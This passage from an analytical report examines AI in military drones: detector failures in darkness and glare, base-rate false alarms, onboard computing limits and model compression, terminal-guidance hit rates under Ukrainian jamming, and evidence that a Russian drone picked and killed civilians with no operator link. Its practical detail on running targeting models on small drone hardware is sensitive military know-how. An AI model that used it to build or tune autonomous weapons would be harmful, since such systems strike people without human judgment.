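| Clear | 77% | 89% |
| Sun glare on water | 65% | 67% |
| Smoke | 41% | 39% |
| Dust | 10% | 6% |
| Heavy rain | 6% | 86% |
| Motion blur | 0.3% | 48% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

All three detectors found nobody in the low-light images, which had about a twentieth of the original light, comparable to a dim dusk. Dust did far more harm than smoke, although both reduced image contrast almost equally, so a rough measure of visibility would not have predicted the result. The large differences for rain and blur may have little to do with altitude, because Vinaykumar and Kamasani scaled these effects to image size, which made them several times larger relative to the people in the high-altitude photographs.

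Altered images only approximate real darkness, so the students also ran the YOLO model on 300 real drone photographs taken at dusk or at night. It found 2 of the 759 people in them. The setting may explain some of the failure, since the photographs showed city scenes and the model had trained on staged rescues in open terrain. A thermal camera would be a better remedy than extra training on darkened images. That training raised the share of people the model found in the darkest altered images from zero to 19 percent, but the model still found only 4 of the 759 people in the real photographs.

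A detector returns an empty list both when no one is there and when it fails to detect people who are. If the picture goes dark, a person watching the video might notice, but a drone without a link has no one watching. It needs some other check, such as a light sensor, to determine that its detector has stopped working.

Speed is less of an obstacle. The detector in *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026), designed for small objects seen from drones, processed 24.3 images per second on a small computer of the kind drones and robots carry. Two simpler models reached 37.3 and 41.5 images per second, but their average precision was 2.9 and 4.4 points lower. The paper cites 20 images per second as the usual minimum for flight below 30 km/h. At 24.3 images per second, a drone flying at 100 km/h moves about 1.1 meters between images.

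### False alarms when targets are rare

Even a detector that performs well in tests can be wrong most of the time if real targets are rare. Suppose a drone's camera passes over 1,000 objects, of which 10 are real targets. The detector finds 90 percent of the targets, which gives 9 correct reports. It also wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 990 objects, which adds about 20 false ones. Fewer than a third of its 29 reports are right. In general, the share of correct reports is

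pr / (pr + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of objects that are real targets, r the share of targets the detector finds and f the share of other objects it wrongly flags. Here the result is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0198), or about 31 percent. If half of the objects were real targets, the same detector would be right 98 percent of the time. A manufacturer's accuracy figure therefore can't tell a commander how far to trust a report unless the commander also knows how common targets are in the area.

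In the first case, nine out of ten reports would be right only if the detector flagged no more than about 0.1 percent of the other objects, a twentieth of the original rate. Raising the confidence threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more real targets. Checking the same object in several images has limited benefit, because a shed that looks like a truck in one image will probably look like one in the next.

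The false-alarm rate can also change during a flight. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's test, strong glare raised one detector's false alarms from 33 to 655, making nearly half of its reports wrong. Those images contained more than one person each on average, so an even larger share of reports would be false over mostly empty ground.

Detector errors matter little when a pilot has marked the target. The tracker follows only the marked truck, so it makes no difference if the detector would have mistaken a nearby shed for a target. If the detector suggests targets and the pilot confirms one, a false alarm takes a moment of the pilot's attention. The detector's error alone does not cause an attack, though a pilot who is used to seeing correct suggestions may confirm a wrong one too quickly.

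A self-targeting drone that attacked the first object its detector reported would pass about 35 objects on average before attacking, and more than two-thirds of the time it would hit something other than a real target. If the area contained no targets, every attack would be a mistake. Software that heads for the closest match, as UNN describes, will always find one unless it also has a minimum threshold for match quality.

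A force can improve these odds by sending such drones only where nearly every vehicle is military, such as on a supply road behind the front. In a city, where a few armed opponents may live among hundreds of thousands of other people, real targets would be far rarer than the one in a hundred assumed here.

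## How much AI fits on board, and what still needs a data center?

Trackers, detectors and map-matching networks can run on a computer the size of a credit card. A language model that can answer questions about a picture needs roughly a thousand times as much memory as a compact detector, and the largest models don't fit on any small drone. The main limits are the power a machine can spare and the size and speed of its computer's memory.

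### From a hobby board to a data center

AI for drones and robots runs on three tiers of hardware: onboard computers, local servers at a base or in a vehicle, and central compute. The Raspberry Pi, a hobby computer that draws up to about 10 watts, is at the bottom of the onboard tier. The 1 GB version of the current model launched at $45. It has no chip designed for AI, so its main processor does most of the AI work.

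NVIDIA's Jetson Orin is a family of small computers with a graphics processor (GPU), which suits neural networks because it does many calculations at once. The smallest Orin, the Nano, has 4 or 8 GB of memory, draws 7 to 25 watts and measures about 7 by 4.5 centimeters. The largest has 64 GB and draws up to 60 watts, or 75 in its industrial version. The newer Jetson AGX Thor has 128 GB and draws up to 130 watts.

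By July 2026, NVIDIA had raised the price of its Orin Nano developer kit, a module on a board with connectors, from $249 to $399, and that of its Thor kit from $3,499 to $5,499, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. NVIDIA didn't explain the increases, but Raspberry Pi blamed its own price rises on the cost of memory, which had gone up sevenfold for the company in a year.

Engineers measure a model's size by its number of weights, also called parameters. At 4 bits per weight, a billion weights take up half a gigabyte. The last column of the table assumes that the weights fill two-thirds of the memory and other software uses the rest. The figures for servers and data centers are rough because designs vary widely.

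| Computer | Memory | Power | Price | Largest model at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard: Raspberry Pi 5 | 1–16 GB | Up to about 10 W | From $45 | 1–20 billion parameters |
| Onboard: Jetson Orin Nano kit | 8 GB | 7–25 W | $399 | 10 billion |
| Onboard, large machines: Jetson AGX Thor kit | 128 GB | 40–130 W | $5,499 | 170 billion |
| Local server with one gaming GPU | 24 GB on the GPU | About 0.5 kW | A few thousand dollars | 30 billion |
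| Local server with eight data-center GPUs | About 1,100 GB | About 10 kW | Several hundred thousand dollars | 1.5 trillion |
| Central compute | Thousands of such servers | Tens to hundreds of megawatts | Up to billions of dollars | Any current model |

Small drones can't power the most capable onboard computers. According to *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs*, by Niculescu, Lamberti and colleagues (2021), a half-kilogram drone about 25 centimeters across typically uses some 50 watts, of which 5 to 15 percent goes to electronics. That leaves 2.5 to 7.5 watts, barely enough for an Orin Nano at its lowest setting. Even with 15 percent going to electronics, a drone would need almost 900 watts in total to run a Thor at full power. Ground robots can spare more power for computing because they don't need any to stay in the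 air.

### Making a model smaller

The simplest way to shrink a model is to store its weights less precisely, which engineers call quantization. During training, each weight usually takes up 16 or 32 bits. Quantization replaces it with

w ≈ s · q,

where q is a small whole number and s is a scale shared by a group of weights. With 8 bits, q can take 256 values, and with 4 bits only 16. If s is 0.1, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. Each rounding error is small, but there are millions of them, and they can change the model's answer.

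A model can lose almost no accuracy when its numbers are reduced to 8 bits. Niculescu and colleagues used a 27-gram drone, about 10 centimeters across, with a camera and a model that predicts a steering angle and the probability of a collision. Reducing the model's numbers from 16 to 8 bits halved the memory it needed, and its accuracy at predicting collisions stayed at about 90 percent. With software that also made better use of the chip, the model ran up to 1.6 times faster and processed up to 19 images per second. Computing used less than 1.6 percent of the drone's power.

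The drone also flew well with the smaller model. Flying at 1.41 meters per second, it stopped 0.42 meters short of an obstacle that suddenly appeared 1.5 meters ahead. It flew a 110-meter path indoors in 56 seconds, and its longest flight, along a city street, lasted almost three minutes. The team used the drone's Wi-Fi only for debugging and showing video. But the drone only avoided obstacles and stayed in a lane, which is easier than finding a particular place or object.

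Four bits usually cost more accuracy than eight, especially in small models, which have fewer weights to make up for the errors.

Another method, pruning, sets the weights that matter least to zero. It saves time only if the chip can skip the zeros. NVIDIA's advertised speed for the Thor, 2,070 trillion operations per second, applies to 4-bit numbers and "sparse" models, in which half the weights are zero in a regular pattern. A model without this compression runs more slowly, so buyers can't compare that figure directly with the 275 trillion NVIDIA gives for the largest Orin.

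Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, a method called distillation. For one image, the large model might give "truck" a score of 80 percent, "bus" 15 percent and "shed" 5 percent. The small model learns to reproduce all three scores, which contain more information than the label "truck" because they show which objects look alike. The small model doesn't need the large one after training, so the large one can stay in a data center.

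Distillation works best for narrow tasks. Chen, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) warn in *CoDrone* that models distilled to between 1 and 3 billion parameters become significantly worse at tasks that combine images and language. They say common models with about 7 billion parameters need 20 GB of memory or more, and conclude that such models belong in the cloud. That figure makes sense for 16-bit weights, which take up 14 GB before the model has processed anything. At 4 bits the weights take up 3.5 GB, so memory is a much weaker reason to run these models in the cloud.

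### A language model on a small computer

A model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 GB at 16 bits, twice what an Orin Nano has. At 4 bits it needs

8 billion × 0.5 bytes = 4 GB,

which fits and leaves some room for the operating system and the camera software.

Speed is the next limit. A language model writes one word piece at a time (usually a short word or part of a longer one), and for each piece the processor has to read all the model's weights from memory. The number of pieces per second therefore can't exceed B/M, where B is the memory bandwidth (the data delivered per second) and M is the size of the model, and real speeds are lower. The 8 GB Orin Nano's memory delivers 102 GB per second, so the limit for a 4 GB model is 102/4, or about 25 pieces per second. Before a software update, the bandwidth was 68 GB per second, according to NVIDIA, and the limit was 17. On a Raspberry Pi 5,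 the limit is about 4.

A language model that produces 25 tokens per second writes faster than most people read, but that is slow for flying. A 50-token answer takes two seconds, during which a drone at 100 km/h covers 56 meters. The model could help decide which road to search next, while a detector and tracker handle the steering. Reading a 5-megabyte detector from memory 30 times a second uses only 0.15 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, so the detector's speed depends mostly on how fast the processor calculates.

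The text a model is processing also takes up memory. In a typical 8-billion-parameter model, each token (a word or part of a word) of instructions, reports or earlier answers adds about 130 KB. A long report of 30,000 tokens would need another 4 GB, which would fill the Orin Nano's memory. The drone could carry a short mission order and a brief log of what it has seen, but not the records of a whole campaign.

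### What a drone gains from a server

Chen and colleagues divided the work of flying among all three tiers. On board, a Jetson Nano, an older and weaker computer than the Orin Nano, ran a small network that turned a black-and-white camera image into a steering angle and a collision probability. A local server with a gaming GPU could run the same network and, when needed, a larger model that estimates the distance to objects in the image. If an obstacle was too close, the software slowed the drone to half speed or stopped it. In confusing situations, the drone hovered and sent its camera image to a language model in the cloud, which chose a maneuver.

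Another small network on the drone controlled where the calculations ran. When the connection slowed, it moved navigation on board or compressed the images further before sending them.

The drone flew only in simulation, along a virtual coastline, with connection speeds based on recordings from a 3G phone network. Chen and colleagues report that the full system flew 40 percent farther on average than the comparison methods. Most of those methods also relied on a server, so the figure doesn't show how much performance a drone loses when its link fails.

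Two narrower comparisons are more useful. Among versions that did all their computing on the server, adding the distance model extended flights by up to 80 meters. Adding the cloud language model increased the average distance by up to 62 meters. Without that model, the drone hovered for a fixed time in difficult situations and then resumed its usual navigation.

In one case the drone had flown into roadside bushes. The language model turned it 120 degrees, moved it two meters to the right, corrected its heading by 10 degrees and handed control back. The small network had no representation of a road to return to. A drone needs this kind of help in rare situations, so it can still fly most of the time without it. In these tests of different connections to the cloud, the drone flew at no more than 1.5 meters per second and had time to stop and wait for an answer, but a fixed-wing drone can't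 hover while it waits.

Deng, Gao and colleagues argue in *Collaborative Air-Ground Sensing, Communication, Computing, Storage, and Intelligence for Low-Altitude Economy* (2026) that GPUs often weigh too much and draw too much power to be practical on drones. Their main example is navigation between tall buildings that block satellite signals. The drone extracts and compresses features from its camera images, and a ground server does the heavy calculations and sends back a position. Sharma's test flights show that a small drone can match images with a map by itself, at least at low speed. A server may still give better results when the drone has a working link.

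### Models that move robots

Robots that handle objects need more than a detector, and developers increasingly use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction such as "put the box on the shelf" and produce movements for the robot's joints. Many have a few billion parameters. The weights of a model with 4 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, take up 4 GB. A Thor, whose memory delivers 273 GB per second, can read them at most 68 times per second, and an Orin Nano about 25 times. The calculations may take longer than reading the weights, but even a few passes per second can be enough because many of these models plan a short series of movements in each pass.

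NVIDIA markets the Thor for humanoid robots and says its Jetson kits can run openly available generative models without the cloud. A robot with this hardware therefore doesn't have to depend on a data center. But whether it can do a job reliably depends on its training, its hands and how closely the room resembles those it has practiced in.

### Large open models on a local server

The largest openly available models have about a trillion parameters. At 4 bits, one of them needs

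1 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 500 GB.

The model would nearly fill the 512 GB of memory on four Thors, which together draw more than 500 watts at full power. A server with eight data-center GPUs has about twice the memory the model needs and draws about 10 kilowatts, which a generator on a trailer can supply. No small drone could carry this equipment, but a base, a ship or a large truck could hold it.

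Reading 500 GB for every word piece would be slow even for a server. Many of the largest models avoid this by dividing their weights into groups, called experts, and using only a few for each piece. If a model uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each piece, it reads about 16 GB. All 500 GB must still be in memory, because the next piece may need different experts.

A server can also answer several requests at once. It reads a set of weights from memory and applies them to every request that needs them before reading the next set. One server could therefore answer requests from many drones and robots, if they have a working link to it. That link can be a cable or a short-range radio, with no connection to the outside world.

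The developer of an open model publishes its weights. Once a force has downloaded them, the developer can't switch the model off, and the copy still works if a distant data center is destroyed. A closed model runs only on computers its owner controls, so a force that rents one loses access when the connection drops. Open models generally trail the best closed ones, so a force that switched to one on a local server would probably lose some capability, but far less than if it had no large model at all.

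Russian developers adapt open American, French and Chinese models for government and military use instead of training large models from scratch, according to the CSIS report *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026). The models include Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek.

### Work that doesn't fit on the machine

Long plans are hard for small models partly because errors accumulate. If a small model gets each step of a 50-step plan right 98 percent of the time, the whole plan succeeds 36 percent of the time, assuming errors are independent and nobody corrects them. With a larger model that gets each step right 99.5 percent of the time, the plan succeeds 78 percent of the time. An accuracy loss that hardly matters when a drone classifies one truck can ruin a plan for moving supplies, machines and people over several days.

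Combining reports from many sources depends on communication as much as computing. An onboard computer might be able to compare a hundred reports, but a drone without a data link doesn't receive them. The comparison is necessary because two drones may have seen the same truck or given the same road different coordinates. A local server can do this for the units it can reach, and Ukraine's Delta system does it on a much larger scale in the cloud.

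Training a new large model is the clearest case for central compute. A common rule of thumb for language models puts the number of operations at

C ≈ 6 · N · D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of word pieces in the training text. For 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion word pieces, C is about 7 × 10²³. An Orin Nano at its advertised 67 trillion operations per second would need 340 years. It couldn't even start, because training requires the computer to store extra numbers for each weight, often 16 bytes per parameter in total, or 128 GB for this model.

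According to Bondar, Russia plans to expand its national computing capacity from 0.073 to 1 exaflop by 2030. One exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. If every chip worked only on the same training at full speed, it would take a little over eight days at 1 exaflop and almost four months at 0.073. Retraining a small detector takes far less computing, and a local server can handle it.

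### Where the hardware comes from

To find out whose chips could run AI on board Russian drones, Bondar used a Ukrainian military intelligence database of more than 5,350 components recovered from Russian weapons. As of January 2026, 705 of them came from drones and were relevant to AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors.

Companies based in the United States made about 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory units and 38 percent of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of all the components. These shares are based on company headquarters, and the factories may be in other countries. China matters more as a supply route. After the United States and its allies tightened export restrictions in 2022, it became the main channel through which chips and other electronics reach Russia.

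The count is a poor measure of how many Russian drones use AI, because Bondar included every processor that could theoretically support it. She cautions that the parts alone don't prove a drone was autonomous. Swiss companies account for more than a fifth of the processors. Many of these are probably simple control chips from STMicroelectronics, a Geneva-based company that also makes the flight-control chip in the 27-gram drone. These chips can stabilize a drone but can run only tiny neural networks.

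Jetson modules are much stronger evidence, and investigators have found them in several Russian weapons. US export controls cover data center GPUs but not small modules like the Jetson Orin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Students and companies in most other countries can therefore buy the modules freely, and some can end up with resellers. Shipping them to Russia is still illegal because the country faces much broader restrictions on electronics. NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware that it doesn't sell the modules in Russia and can't track them after a sale.

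The modules would be hard to control more tightly because they are small, cheap and common in civilian products. Larger equipment also reaches Russia. Bondar cites 2024 reporting that shipments from India to Russia included servers with $300 million worth of NVIDIA chips, some of them sent through pharmaceutical companies.

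## How well has terminal guidance worked under jamming in Ukraine?

Terminal guidance automatically steers a drone over the last part of its flight, in most Ukrainian systems toward a target that a pilot has marked. Officials and manufacturers credit it with very high hit rates, but many pilots who tried it in 2024 and 2025 were disappointed. No one seems to have published an independent measurement of how often it works under jamming, so the evidence consists of interviews, official claims, combat videos and a few firing-range tests.

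### Hit rates with and without guidance

Ukrainian drone operators told CSIS that FPV missions typically succeeded 10 to 15 percent of the time, rising to 30 to 50 percent for highly skilled pilots. Russian jamming caused some of the failures, but pilots also lost the signal behind hills, misjudged moving targets and flew into jamming by their own side.

CSIS's summary gives a success rate of around 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation, a term that includes terminal guidance, and around 70 to 80 percent with it. According to the summary, one or two drones can often do what used to take eight or nine. If each drone has the same independent chance p of hitting, a hit takes 1/p drones on average.

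| Type of mission | Reported hit rate | Drones per hit (1/p) |
|---|---|---|
| Most FPV missions | 10–15% | 7–10 |
| Highly skilled FPV pilots | 30–50% | 2–3 |
| Without autonomous navigation | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| With autonomous navigation | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |

At a hit rate of 15 percent, each hit takes about seven drones, and at 75 percent it takes about 1.3. Eight or nine drones per hit would mean a rate of 11 to 13 percent, so CSIS's figures are roughly consistent. CSIS also claims that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, which is harder to reconcile with these figures because going from 15 to 75 percent is a fivefold increase. For a pilot who already hits 40 percent of the time, reaching 75 percent would less than double the rate.

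An average hit rate can also hide how many drones the hardest targets require. Suppose half the targets are under heavy jamming, and drones have a 5 percent hit rate against them and a 25 percent hit rate against the rest. The average hit rate is 15 percent, which would imply about seven drones per hit. But the heavily jammed targets require an average of 20 drones each and the others require 4, so the average across all targets is 12.

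A hit doesn't always destroy the target. CSIS found that guided drones usually reach a tank or trench but may miss its most vulnerable point, so destroying a tank can take more than the calculated 1.3 drones.

All these rates come from a study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Pilots may misremember their record, and manufacturers have a product to sell. A controlled trial would send the same pilots against similar targets under the same jamming, with the guidance switched on for some flights and off for others.

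Terminal guidance could plausibly bring a large improvement where jamming covers only the area around the target. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within about 200 to 300 meters. A drone flying at 100 km/h crosses 300 meters in about 11 seconds, so if the pilot marks the target before the drone enters that range, the software has to steer alone only for those 11 seconds.

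### The first modules

Russia introduced machine vision on its Lancet-3 loitering munition in the second half of 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War. A combat video from January 2024 showed a Lancet-3 locking onto an armored vehicle, then swerving at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. Euromaidan Press' *They evolve* (2024) dates the first Russian use of self-guiding FPV drones to February 2024 and the first Ukrainian use to March.

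Large-scale use of terminal guidance in Ukraine began in March 2024, but interest had fallen sharply by June, according to Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the Ukrainian company Twist Robotics, in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025). He says a competitor had sold cheap kits without training, and soldiers who configured them badly concluded that the guidance didn't work. Sakharchuk has a commercial reason to blame a rival, but the article also reports that soldiers who had paid for such upgrades themselves didn't want to keep paying after seeing the results.

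Price was probably not the main obstacle. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at the Ukrainian government's defense technology accelerator Brave1, estimated that simple AI targeting added about $150 per drone. That raises the price of a $500 drone by 30 percent, so the upgrade pays for itself if the hit rate rises by more than 30 percent, for example from 15 to 20 percent. A system that raised the hit rate to 75 percent would clearly be worth the price. If soldiers who had tried the early kits stopped buying them, the kits' hit rate was probably far below 75 percent.

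Other modules did reach regular production. The Fourth Law, whose guidance takes over for the last 500 meters, told CSIS that its camera and small computer board cost around $50 to $100 and that dozens of drone manufacturers were using the module. Terminal guidance is the first of five steps the company plans toward full autonomy. Manufacturers described another system, VGI-9, as one of the most widely used and said it could hit targets moving at up to 80 km/h. Still, the 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukrainian forces began buying in 2024 were about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones in that year's contracts.

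### Doubts in 2025

On June 2, 2025, the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine was yet using drones with AI or machine learning at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw" and said it worked only moderately well on the short-range drones used along the front. These drones had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras couldn't recognize a target from 500 meters away. The manufacturer said the guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones, which fly farther.

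Pilots had similar complaints. Bohdan, a pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was unfinished and struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in another brigade, said that trees confused the software and that it could mistake shiny puddles for vehicles. In one attack on a hidden vehicle, his team switched the guidance on only after the first hit. He found such systems most useful when the target was already burning and easy to see.

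These accounts seem more informative about ordinary use than VGI-9's advertised top speed, because they come from people who were not selling guidance systems. But they cover only a few units and products, and a badly configured kit would produce many of the same failures.

Ukraine's best-known claim for onboard AI concerns Operation Spiderweb, which took place in early June, soon after the Institute for the Study of War published its assessment. Ukrainian agents hid attack drones in trucks and had the trucks driven close to Russian air bases. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* reports that one base was 4,300 kilometers from Ukraine and that pilots in Ukraine launched the drones remotely. Ukraine reported hitting 41 aircraft. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, it also claimed that some drones lost their signal, used AI to help them continue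 along a planned route, and set off their warheads automatically when they detected the target.

Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the Ukrainian organization Dignitas, described a smaller role for the AI, telling Euromaidan Press that it mainly stabilized the drones and supported their operators, and made no decisions about targets. Both accounts could be true if most drones kept their links and a few didn't, but Ukraine doesn't seem to have said how many drones finished their attacks without their operators or what they hit. Even a confirmed number would be weak evidence about attacks on trucks at the front, because a bomber parked at a known base is large and stationary, and planners can study it in satellite photos for weeks.

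### The fiber-optic alternative

While machine vision fell short of expectations, Russia expanded its use of fiber-optic FPV drones, which resist jamming and let the pilot steer until impact. Russian forces used them while retaking most of the territory that Ukraine had seized in the Kursk region. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former head of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that fiber had been far more effective than AI targeting, which often failed in unusual situations.

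The fiber's weight limits how far a drone can fly. Ordinary coated fiber weighs roughly 70 grams per kilometer, so 20 kilometers weigh about 1.4 kilograms without the spool, a large part of what a small FPV drone can lift. The fiber can also catch on trees or buildings, which makes sharp turns and flights through woods risky. The drone still needs a trained pilot throughout its flight, so fiber doesn't help an army that is short of people. By contrast, CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day.

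Fiber is impractical for deep strikes. A 160-kilometer flight would need about 11 kilograms of it, more than twice the payload of the mid-range drones that Ukraine began using heavily in 2026.

### From FPV drones to mid-range strikes

By late 2025, some pilots considered terminal guidance essential. Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, quote a pilot who attacked what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometers away and said he could not have hit it without the guidance. Ukraine had introduced dozens of such systems, some on thousands of drones, but people in the industry said the software often needed improvement and its performance depended on battlefield conditions.

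Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 on FPV drones and to spring 2026 on fixed-wing mid-range drones. He argues that it has largely solved the jamming problem that had disillusioned a Slovak volunteer on an FPV team a year earlier. Russian forces intercepted the video feed of a Ukrainian FPV drone, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* reports that the footage shows the drone locking onto its target and continuing the attack after losing its signal. This is some evidence that the guidance works, but one successful attack doesn't establish a hit rate, and failures are less likely to become public.

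The Hornet, made by the American company Perennial Autonomy, is the best-known of the mid-range drones. It is propeller-driven, has a wingspan of about two meters, carries around 5 kilograms, and costs between $5,000 and $12,000. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, a report for the defense publisher Janes, says that Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them in three months, or about 110 a day, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance. Both claims come from one unnamed defense source, who gave no hit rate. Rozouvan places the targets inside Russia, but many of the published strikes were on roads in occupied parts of Ukraine.

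Counts by outside observers are much lower. The analysis group Tochnyi documented at least 288 mid-range strikes in March 2026, about twice as many as in February, according to El Español's *Kiev ensaya una nueva táctica aérea* (2026) ("Kyiv tests a new aerial tactic"). Dividing such a count by the number of Hornets launched would not give a hit rate, because the 10,000 covers roughly June to August, Tochnyi's total isn't limited to Hornets, and many strikes leave no public trace.

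Success on individual flights also doesn't show how much the campaign hurts Russian supplies. The newsletter Events in Ukraine cites an analyst it considers fairly pro-Ukrainian, who estimates that drones hit at most 1 to 5 percent of vehicles on key roads. The hit rate per drone could still be high, because there may be far more trucks than drones. The estimate also leaves out the time and fuel Russian drivers lose when they take longer routes to avoid attacks.

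### Tests on firing ranges

The closest thing to a controlled trial was a test that Ukraine's Ministry of Defense and Brave1 ran in September 2026. Seven companies each had up to three attempts to hit a moving, lightly armored vehicle, according to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* (2026). The drone had to fly two kilometers, lock on from at least 500 meters away and finish the attack with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven companies passed, which required two hits.

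If each attempt has a chance p of hitting, the chance of at least two hits in three attempts is

3p² − 2p³.

If p is 75 percent, each company has an 84 percent chance of passing, and the chance that at least six of seven equally good companies pass is about 70 percent. That second chance falls to about 6 percent if p is 50 percent, and to almost zero if p is 15 percent. The result therefore fits CSIS's 70 to 80 percent, at least under the conditions of the test.

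Those conditions were easier than combat. The pilots knew what kind of vehicle to expect, no one was shooting at them, and the published rules do not mention jamming. Taking the pilot's hands off the controls imitates losing the command link after lock-on, but not losing it before the pilot has found the target. The drones were fairly large, with propellers of more than 10 inches and a payload of at least 2 kilograms, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) ("Brave1 explains how it tests drone guidance against moving ground targets").

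Even so, the test resolves part of the 2025 criticism. Six companies showed that their drones could lock onto a moving vehicle from 500 meters and hit it repeatedly. The manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War had described this as a problem 16 months earlier. It remains uncertain whether the drones can do it among trees, smoke and decoys.

The ministry did use several kinds of jamming in an earlier test, in April 2026. FPV drones from eight manufacturers flew up to 25 kilometers, and some completed their tasks, according to Головне в Україні's *В Україні випробували нові FPV-дрони, стійкі до РЕБ* ("Ukraine has tested new jamming-resistant FPV drones"). The ministry didn't say in its announcement whether the drones used AI guidance or simply had better radios.

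The ministry also claims that hits with AI guidance grew tenfold between the start of 2026 and September. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* repeats the claim without independently checking it. Launching ten times as many guided drones would produce the same increase without any improvement in the guidance. The claim is therefore evidence that the technology has spread, which makes the Institute for the Study of War's 2025 judgment about scale out of date, but it doesn't show how reliable the technology is.

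### What still depends on a link

A Hornet can finish an attack without a link, but its operators usually have one for most of the flight. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyzes combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment, says the Hornet communicates with its operator through an onboard Starlink satellite internet terminal. The antenna can lose the satellite in steep dives and sharp maneuvers, and target lock then completes the attack. UNIAN reports him as saying that all the systems now at the front keep a human significantly involved.

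The software may have to fly the drone alone for only a few seconds. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* says the drone's cameras can pick up a target from 300 to 500 meters away on average, a distance it covers in 4 to 9 seconds at a diving speed of 200 to 300 km/h. Pilots from Ukraine's Azov corps say they patrol roads up to 160 kilometers behind the front. Reaching that distance takes more than an hour and a half at the Hornet's usual speed of about 100 km/h. If the Starlink connection holds until the dive, a person can watch the video for nearly all of the flight and decide which truck to attack.

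An Azov officer told The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* that the corps had installed Starlink on its fixed-wing attack drones to help it strike deeper. The new range therefore comes partly from a better link, which makes it hard to tell how many of the 2026 successes are due to the AI. Operators have also reportedly added radios that let Hornets pass signals to one another. Trench Art's *Ukraine Has A Truck-Hunting A.I. Drone* (2026) describes the result as a radio network boosted by Starlink.

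Other drones depend less on a link while they travel. A source in Russia's security services told the state news agency TASS that most Ukrainian drones that attack targets in Russia follow preprogrammed routes by themselves, while some of those sent against high-value targets remain under active control. Preprogrammed routes work for targets such as refineries because they don't move. As of early 2025, the long-range Lyutyi drone, reportedly responsible for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian refineries, flew parts of its route by itself, but a person mostly steered the final approach.

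Some manufacturers design their drones not to work without a link. The Latvian company Origin Robotics uses AI to guide its Blaze interceptor toward other aircraft, but a person has to confirm the attack. The drone destroys itself if the connection breaks.

Relying on Starlink also lets a private company cut the drones' connection. Russian developers began fitting Starlink terminals to attack drones in large numbers around January 2026, which extended the drones' reach behind Ukrainian lines. On February 1, SpaceX blocked the service for Russian users in Ukraine, and the Institute for the Study of War soon reported that Russia was less able to strike Ukrainian supply lines. The block did not affect the drones' onboard computers, but terminal guidance could not replace the connection that distant pilots had used to find targets.

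## Have drones chosen their own targets with no link to anyone?

Drones have probably chosen their own targets with no link to anyone, although every public case leaves something unproven. In most of the Ukrainian attacks described so far, a pilot marked the target and the software finished the attack. With self-targeting, nobody chooses or confirms what the drone hits. The Harpy has hunted radars this way for decades. The newer claims concern cheap drones that use a camera to pick out fuel tanks, vehicles or people.

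To show that a drone chose its own target with no link to anyone, investigators need evidence that nobody could steer it during the attack and that its software picked the target instead of flying to stored coordinates. Wreckage can show whether there was a link, since a drone without an antenna or modem can't receive commands. What the software did is harder to establish, and video of the flight can mislead. For example, the Russian manufacturer ZALA Aero credited its upgraded Lancet with hitting a fast Ukrainian naval drone. Ukrainian specialists told Bondar that the flight path fitted a human pilot better than onboard AI, although the hit had looked like a success for the AI.

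### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The fullest account is a New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). It is based on interviews with Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city.

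The drone was a Molniya, a simple fixed-wing aircraft made of foam and plywood. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the reasons investigators believe nobody was steering it. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the six or so in the group was transmitting. They carried NVIDIA Jetson Orin computers. The module from this attack was not encrypted, so investigators could see stored terrain images, which the drone could use to stay on course, and read code that showed which types of object it would attack, such as propane tanks.

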